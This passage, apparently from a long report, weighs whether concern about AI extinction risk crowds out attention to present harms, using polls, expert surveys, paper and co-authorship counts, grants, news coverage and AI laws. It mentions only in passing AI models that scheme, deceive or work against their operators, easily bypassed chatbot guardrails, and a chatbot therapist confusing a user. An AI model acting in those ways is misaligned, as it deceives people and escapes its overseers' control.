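Campaigners also test messages, but to learn which ones make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they tested them on 1,063 Americans to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

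Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

Respondents in this test had to choose between messages, which makes it a better model of scarce attention than a set of ratings. But everyone chose from the same 18 messages, and nobody read about extinction beforehand, so the test can't show whether talk of extinction makes people care less about jobs. It does show that when the two compete directly for Americans' attention, jobs usually win. That should partly reassure critics who fear that the public will abandon everyday concerns for science fiction. It doesn't address their fear about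 politicians and donors, who may respond to quite different messages.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject. One of the mental health messages, about a chatbot therapist that left someone unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Extinction might have done better with better-written messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues sympathize with people who fear extinction. They want voters to demand independent audits, liability rules and safety tests out of concern for jobs and children, and hope the same rules will later reduce catastrophic risks. They attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of anything comparable in their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations applies to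 AI.

A live argument may affect people's views more than a slogan does. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed the book for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised objections, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed both surveys.

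The 89 respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from wide bands, and the median answer moved up by one band, from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher figure afterwards. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

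The participants had chosen to attend an evening talk on why everyone might die, so their starting figure of 50 per cent can't be used to estimate the public's view. There was no control group, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. The most serious gap for the distraction argument is that Kestin and Soares didn't ask about present harms. Two more questions, on bias and on jobs, would have shown whether the hour-long talk left people less concerned about either.

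### What experts and researchers name first

If extinction had taken over the field's thinking, experts should name it as their main worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire several times and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds.

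Each expert picked the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of what is real | 21.6% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The top risk got only about twice the 12.5 per cent that each would have got if the experts had chosen at random, so no single risk dominated. The list also doesn't divide neatly into extinction risks and present harms. Cyberattacks already happen and could become catastrophic. Power can gradually concentrate in a few companies for years before anyone calls it an emergency, and a permanent concentration of power would itself be an existential catastrophe.

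The same experts estimated how likely each risk was to produce a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. They gave dangerous capabilities 21.5 per cent, weapons and cyberattacks 21 per cent, and false or misleading information 12.8 per cent. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above 100 billion dollars, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030.

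The experts may also be unusually worried people. The team invited 826 directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through a public form. The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and someone who has spent a career on cyberattacks is likely to think them serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They also left harm to AI systems out of their charts, because the severity scale covered damage to people, property, institutions and the environment, and the experts couldn't work out how to apply it to a machine. The low scores for AI welfare therefore don't measure how much these experts care about sentience.

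Some risks ranked differently for concern than for severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity. Asking people what worries them can therefore produce a different ranking from asking what would do the most damage, and the two sides in the dispute over distraction often cite one kind of survey against the other.

A team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and the effect on jobs at 7.1. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents the results as a correction to the headlines.

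But the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which Kestin and Soares took their wording found a median estimate of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Both results can be true, because a researcher can put that chance at 5 per cent and still worry more about something else. Karanam's survey asked for each person's greatest worry, so it can show that few researchers put extinction first, but not that they are unconcerned about it.

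Researchers did not name the topics that occupy AI ethics much more often. Bias was named by 4.5 per cent, privacy by 4.0 and inequality by 3.8. Another 4.0 per cent named the alignment and control of AI, which Karanam counts separately from existential risk. On these figures, the loudest people on both sides of the public dispute are talking about things that most researchers would not mention first. Researchers most often named other people using AI badly, and were usually vague about who those people were and what they would do.

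Some researchers object to being asked about extinction at all. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone, and that such vague notions serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. If he is right, the survey becomes a distraction, because journalists will report the number it produces. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that at least one survey ought to find out whether most AI researchers think the danger is real. Van Erven could fairly ask for better questions, but Grace has the stronger case, because without any survey the public would have to rely on whichever researchers talk to reporters.

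### Polls after September 2026

In the weeks of alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation, pollsters could question Americans while extinction was constantly in the news. CBS News reported that month, in *Will AI harm humans?*, that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

On 30 September the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Another poll, by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, asked whether the growth of AI carried a "high risk" of various outcomes. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73 per cent for AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65 per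 cent for the loss of many jobs, 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 per cent for greater economic inequality.

The gap between 73 and 33 per cent for extinction comes largely from the wording of the questions. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone can sensibly be concerned about it and still deny that the risk is high. Campaigners can pick whichever number suits their argument, so it helps readers to know which question produced it.

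Extinction came last among these risks even as it was being discussed more than ever. Majorities still thought there was a high risk that AI would take jobs and increase inequality. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, similarly concluded from his university's poll that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, many adults wanted the government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, with about eight in ten calling each extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

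These polls can't show whether concern about jobs or bias fell as concern about extinction rose, because none of them repeats a question asked before September. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* gives older figures from the polling company YouGov. The share of Britons who placed AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 to 17 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and in 2024, 39 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. The figure of 73 per cent two years later comes from a different company that asked a different question, which may explain some of the unusually large increase.

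Worry about AI as a whole may be competing with worry about other subjects. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues report from its results that people ranked AI as a problem below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey predates the alarm of 2026, so it may understate how much AI matters to people now.

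### Whether one worry goes with another

If people had a fixed amount of worry to spend on AI, those who feared superintelligence most would tend to worry less about discrimination. In *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. looked for such patterns among 403 Americans in October 2025, who rated their concern about 16 possible effects of AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Misinformation worried them most, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Bias and discrimination ranked tenth and superintelligence thirteenth, though many neighbouring scores were too close to separate. AI suffering ranked last by a clear margin and was the only item to average less than "somewhat concerned".

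People who were more worried about any one of the sixteen concerns also tended to be more worried about each of the others. The average correlation across the 120 pairs was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A single underlying tendency to worry about AI accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The student's survey of 82 people found a weaker positive correlation, 0.28, between concern about AI safety and concern about AI bias.

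The ABC poll found a similar pattern among voters, with the party more worried about extinction also more worried about other risks. Forty per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Democrats were also more likely to see a high risk of inequality (66 per cent, compared with "just over a third" of Republicans) and of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (68 per cent, compared with 55 per cent).

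Part of the pattern may come from people who tick high numbers for everything on a questionnaire, which creates positive correlations even among unrelated subjects. Sixteen questions in a row about possible dangers would encourage that. Travis M. also gave about half the participants a longer description of each danger, with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in that group, a difference small enough to be chance. People seem to have had fairly settled views already, which would also help explain why five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments changed so little.

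Even a real correlation across people between worry about extinction and worry about present harms doesn't rule out distraction within one person. Someone who worries a great deal about AI may be more concerned than his neighbours about both extinction and deepfakes, and may still think less about deepfakes in a month when newspapers are covering extinction heavily.

Party politics could also separate worries that now go together. In the Clearer Thinking survey, conservatives were slightly less concerned than progressives about inequality and bias, and political views made no clear difference to the other 14 items. A year later, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told Associated Press-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast. The surveys used different questions and samples, so they don't prove that AI became a partisan subject in between. If it does,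 voters may take up or drop the whole set of worries depending on which party voices them, and the order in which they read the headlines will matter much less.

To find out whether attention to extinction risk displaces other concerns, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after a burst of news like the one in September 2026, and make them choose what the government should deal with first.

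## Measures of research, funding and news coverage

If talk of extinction has drawn researchers, donors and editors away from present harms, the shift should show up in conference programmes, grant lists and newspaper archives. Opinion polls don't measure it, because voters don't award research grants or choose front pages.

### Safety and ethics papers since 2020

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to assign one main subject to each of 69,290 papers, based on its title and abstract. Ten leading conferences accepted the papers between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning and language processing, and three cover ethics and society. "Ethics" meant research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. "Safety" meant research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems.

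| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Safety papers first outnumbered ethics papers in 2025. Most of the growth in safety papers came after 2023, when there were only 160. But the number of ethics papers also grew faster than the total number of conference papers. The share of papers on neither subject fell from 95 to 88 per cent, so the increase in safety's share came from other machine learning research rather than from ethics.

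Silva and Oduro nonetheless describe safety as overshadowing ethics, which is fair if it refers to prominence. Ethics made up only 4.2 per cent of papers at the seven technical conferences in 2025. The three ethics conferences published 2.5 per cent of all papers but more than half of those focused on race.

Very little of the safety research is about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of it concerns interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or control of models that might work against their operators. Some interpretability researchers do their work because they fear loss of control, so 28 undercounts the papers motivated by that fear. Still, much of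 this research applies directly to the chatbots that companies sell today, and the spread of those chatbots could explain the research's growth even if the extinction statement had no effect.

Silva and Oduro are more troubled by what the safety papers leave out. Eight of them mention race, and none names Black communities. Other researchers have found that filters for toxic language, which developers use to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English, but they present this as an ethics problem. Part of this gap comes from the classification rules, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. A separate check of vocabulary, which avoids that difficulty, found that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. This is good evidence that the two fields divide up the subject, but not that work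 on racial harm has shrunk, since the number of such papers roughly quadrupled.

The exact totals are less certain than the trend. A second language model repeated the sorting on a sample of the papers. The two models agreed in 85 per cent of cases on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count, but chance alone would have produced much of that agreement.

### Who writes with whom

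In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined who writes papers with whom to see whether the two fields ignore each other. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as purely safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as purely ethics (2,959), and those with both as mixed (609).

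They then built a network of 4,564 authors who had each written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. In this network, 83.1 per cent of links joined authors from the same field. This share is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. About 47 per cent of links joined two safety authors, 36 per cent joined two ethics authors and 17 per cent joined one of each. If the authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would have crossed between fields.

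The separation is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. It labels authors by the keywords in their papers and links those who share a paper, so co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. An author with only safety keywords can never be linked to one with only ethics keywords, because any keyword in their joint paper would disqualify one of them. The 17 links between the two fields must therefore involve people with mixed records whom Roytburg and Miller counted on one side or the other. Just over half the authors in the network had keywords from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one.

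Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but their results concern authors rather than papers. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 88.1 per cent of these chains ran through the 5 per cent of authors with the most collaborators. To compare this with chance, they kept the network as it was and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, which gave 86.4 per cent. When they instead kept each author's number of links but shuffled who was linked to whom, the figure was 77.0 per cent. The real figure is higher than chance would produce, but not by much, because any network in which a few people have many co-authors depends heavily on those few.

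Another of their measures makes the divide look less severe. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. But they connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. A comparison with the gap between two ordinary specialities, such as translation and speech recognition, would help in judging how severe the divide is.

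Keywords are also a crude way to define a field. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which are common throughout computer science. In a trial, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. Even so, when Silva and Oduro reclassified 1,882 of the papers labelled as safety, only 27 per cent fitted the narrower definition. Most of the others were about the reliability of ordinary systems or had no particular connection to safety or ethics. The ethics labels were confirmed much more often, at 81 per cent. The nearly equal totals of 2,874 and 2,959 are therefore a poor guide to how much research concerns advanced AI.

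Both counts leave out company reports and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Roytburg and Miller explain that many preprints later appear at conferences, so including them could count the same work twice. Their data also include no 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. Since the safety community developed mainly outside universities, conference papers probably understate its output more than that of AI ethics.

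### Grants

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that people in AI ethics who complain of lost funding also see the safety community as better organised, and better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. It adds that some people in AI safety deny that there is any imbalance of resources.

Swoboda and colleagues took much of their data from a December 2023 blog post, which examined grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of AI ethics, for signs of lost funding. The table shows the cases where either foundation funded the same organisation in both 2021 and 2023.

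| Funder and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years |
| Ford to Gebru's institute, DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.35m over 2 years |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, three months after the extinction statement, and both were worth more per year than the earlier ones. On 1 November ten American foundations announced they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timetable. But the list includes no follow-up to MacArthur's two-year, $1 million grant to DAIR in 2021.

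These figures are good evidence that funding didn't collapse immediately. They can't rule out a slow decline, because a foundation may take months to decide on a grant and longer to change its priorities. They also stop in 2023, before donors had much time to react to that year's letters, and long before the alarm of 2026.

These figures also can't be compared with funding for AI safety, because the post gives no totals for it. Gary Marcus's figure of close to a billion dollars for "doomers" was a guess, and the $200 million was a promise, so the ratio between them would mean very little. Even a complete list of grants for 2025 or 2026 would leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research and the salaries of university lawyers and sociologists who study discrimination without a special grant. Someone would also have to decide how to classify work that serves both purposes,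 such as training a chatbot not to help a stalker or a bomb-maker. And the list wouldn't show whether its donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms or for something unrelated to AI.

### Searches and followers

The same blog post examined Google searches from January 2022 onwards. Its author assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and present harms, and estimated what further effect searches about existential risk had on searches about present harms. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to increase searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and to reduce searches for copyright. The author treated copyright as the one possible case of distraction, but the results also show a small fall in searches for "AI ethics" that is unlikely to be due to chance.

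The author admitted that this was weak evidence. The method works only if nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, but a single television interview could affect both. Searches for copyright often have nothing to do with AI, so the copyright result is especially hard to interpret.

Critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers faster after the spring of 2023, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all saw sudden jumps around then. But some of the new followers may have come to watch them argue about extinction, in which case the critics became better known without drawing more attention to discrimination.

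On policy, the post relied mainly on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded.

### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured how often journalists write about different dangers of AI. They collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had a language model list and sort the bad effects that each one described. Of these articles, 16,312 described at least one bad effect. The rows add up to more than 100 per cent because an article could describe several effects.

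| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Harmful content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk, and economic risks appeared in about a quarter. So existential risk did not dominate news coverage of AI's dangers over this period. But the figures are totals for almost three years, so they can't show whether articles about discrimination became rarer in the summer of 2023. Counting articles also gives a front-page interview with Hinton the same weight as a sentence at the end of a business story.

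In a test on about a thousand descriptions, the model put 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because many were behind paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted articles from six countries over the same period into a different set of categories. They put 20.0 per cent of the American articles under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". This category includes ordinary malfunctions, so the figure does not measure extinction coverage. Left-wing outlets wrote mostly about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with easily bypassed guardrails, while right-wing outlets concentrated on loss of control and the end of humanity.

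The discrimination category is just as mixed. It accounted for 36.1 per cent of articles in right-wing outlets and 24.9 per cent in left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were prejudiced against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a heavily pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Coverage of discrimination could therefore hold steady even if the harms that AI ethics researchers study disappeared from the news.

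Both counts end almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so they miss the period in which extinction was most prominent.

### Arguments on a podcast

Long interviews reach fewer people than newspapers but let speakers explain their reasoning more fully. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview programme popular with technologists, from April 2018 to March 2026. Their language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each one. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated.

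They then compared optimists with pessimists on the same subject, including people who had never met, to find where their arguments diverged. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a more basic one. On existential risk, 40.1 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about current facts and 11.1 per cent about values.

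Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks defences will keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages much as spam filters block spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single error.

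This supports the view that the argument about extinction is largely technical. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the disagreements concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. That sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the larger share.

Koçak and colleagues compared people who expect disaster with people who don't, rather than people who would prioritise preventing extinction with people who would prioritise present harms. Values may matter more in the dispute over priorities. Bristow and colleagues think people in AI safety tend to ask how to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while people in AI ethics tend to put first those who already bear the heaviest burdens. The podcast's guests also came largely to talk about science and technology, which favours arguments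 about causes.

The podcast's guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk and 120 about jobs, whereas the news articles from 27 countries mentioned economic risks more than three times as often as existential ones. If investors and politicians' advisers learn about AI from programmes like this podcast, they may hear far more about existential risk than newspaper readers do.

### Why growth does not rule out displacement

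Research on present harms grew, but research on safety grew much faster. This is consistent with warnings about extinction having either reduced or increased the number of ethics papers. If ethics would have made up 8 per cent of conference papers in 2025 without the warnings, instead of 6 per cent, there would have been about 1,600 ethics papers rather than 1,200. In that case the warnings reduced the number by 400, even though the field nearly quadrupled in size. If ethics would have stayed at its 2020 share, there would have been about 920 papers, and the warnings added nearly 300. Nobody knows which share is right, and a more accurate count of the papers would not settle the question.

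The 2023 blog post's comparison of AI with environmentalism has the same problem. Over the past three decades, the share of the world's deaths caused by air pollution has fallen while concern about climate change has grown. Climate campaigners therefore don't seem to have stopped governments from cleaning the air, but governments might have cleaned it sooner if they had heard less about the climate.

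Tracking researchers' careers would be more informative than totals. Conference records include authors' names, so someone could count how many of the people who published on fairness between 2020 and 2022 had moved to safety by 2025. They would still need to find out why each person moved, since a researcher may have changed subject because she came to fear extinction or because an AI company offered her a better salary. Students who might have chosen AI ethics but went straight into safety would be harder to find, because they would have no ethics papers in the records.

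When an agenda has a fixed number of places, giving more to one subject leaves fewer for the other. The British government's AI summit in November 2023 had four round tables on risk. Three covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered fairness, human rights and democracy. The organisers said this was because existing international and national bodies were best placed to deal with present harms.

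## What governments and legislatures have done about each

That summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Just before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that large technology companies had seats while the people AI already affects did not. Their examples of those affected included workers fired by algorithms and people marked down by lenders for their postcode.

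Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the opening day. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family when biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. Harris was arguing about priority and wanted governments to deal with the full range of dangers, though neither case is an existential risk in the usual sense. President Biden had tried to do that in the executive order he signed two days earlier. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and told agencies to address discrimination by software that screens tenants.

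Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced models and also mentioned bias and privacy. The declaration was not legally binding. Present harms lost discussion time at Bletchley, which matters if such discussions later lead to laws.

Governments gave extinction risk less attention at later summits. France dropped "safety" from the title and called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. About 60 countries signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government said the text did too little on global governance and national security. A year later, India chose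 "People, Planet and Progress" as the themes of its AI Impact Summit in Delhi and assigned one of seven working groups to safe and trusted AI.

Present harms got more room in the summit declarations once extinction risk left the agenda, as one would expect if it had been crowding them out at Bletchley. But no government accepted a binding duty to prevent those harms, and investment and national competition took up much of the agenda in Paris. Summits are a weak test of this, though, because they don't make law.

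### Two institutes under new names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025, in the same week as the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

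This is the best example of a public body that stopped working on a present harm but kept working on catastrophic risk. However, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects included present harms such as fraud and AI-made images of child abuse. The government didn't say it had dropped bias in order to study extinction. Ministers paired bias with freedom of speech, perhaps to stay out of an American political quarrel, since President Trump had taken office a few weeks earlier.

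Under Trump, the US federal government retreated from both subjects. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement for powerful models and its instructions on discrimination. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American AI Safety Institute, removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the goals it set its outside research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

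### Sorting the laws

Legislators usually write about catastrophic risk, which has a far lower threshold than extinction. California's SB 53, for instance, covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The table sorts the main measures by what they are mainly meant to prevent.

| Measure | Main target | Binding? | Position in autumn 2026 |
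|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Present harms | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Both | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Present harms | Yes | In force |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Yes | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Both | On auditors only | Auditors must register from 2029 |
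| California SB 947 | Present harms | Yes | Takes effect July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Yes | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Yes | Enacted |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Present harms | Yes | Due January 2027, enforcement suspended |
| White House accord | Catastrophic risk | No | Six companies signed in September 2026 |

The table overstates the share of laws on catastrophic risk because it includes nearly all of the American laws on that subject but only a few of the other AI laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By October 2026, three states had laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws, which all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

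A count of laws can also overstate what legislatures have done. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an issue of an AI policy newsletter, describes most of the 2025 bills as harmless to industry, for example because they set up study committees or punished individuals who distribute AI-made child pornography. Bills that would impose new duties on companies, on subjects such as algorithmic pricing, companion chatbots and liability, did not appear in large numbers until 2026. Legislators therefore turned to many present harms in earnest three years after the extinction statement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the statement had filled their agendas.

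Laws on catastrophic risk also take less legislative time than their fame suggests, since states can borrow from one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in American and foreign rules for the most powerful models: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing dangerous abilities, and taking steps to reduce the danger. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, agreed to sign the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

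### Europe postpones one half

The European Union put both kinds of rule into one law. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI such as sorting job applicants or assisting the police. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. A developer whose model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must now assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and serious harm to fundamental rights.

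Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted adding binding rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act. The dispute endangered the whole Act, including its rules on hiring and policing, but both sets of rules eventually passed.

The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed the EU's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still took effect on schedule in August 2026. Someone who knew only these dates could reasonably conclude that the EU had put future dangers ahead of discrimination.

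The Commission had other reasons for the delay. It said that the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk duties were not ready, and it wanted to reduce the burden on European business. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year pause on both halves of the Act, so they were not trying to trade one for the other. The Omnibus also addressed a present harm by adding to the list of forbidden practices. From December 2026 it bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse.

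*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety write. It counts the slimmer European Act as a defeat for its own side, along with the American retreat from regulation and Britain's stalled AI bill. Britain held the Bletchley summit, and in 2024 its government promised to impose duties on developers of the most powerful models. But Parliament legislated first on a present harm, using a 2025 act on data to make creating intimate deepfakes a crime.

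### California's second attempts

California's record is the most useful for testing whether existential risk and present harms compete for attention, because one governor, Gavin Newsom, has decided on many bills about each. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk that would have required developers to test the largest models and made them liable for some of the damage. Members of Congress from California had lobbied him to veto it, arguing that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected proven ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and workplace displacement. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this "bad-faith whataboutism" and said that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other bills, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

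*Risk Assessment* concludes that the argument worked. Newsom gave other reasons, though they overlapped with it. Besides his complaint about smaller models, he objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, according to Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. The letter is at least a documented attempt to use present harms to stop a law on catastrophic risk. There is no equally clear example of someone using catastrophic risk to stop a law on present harms.

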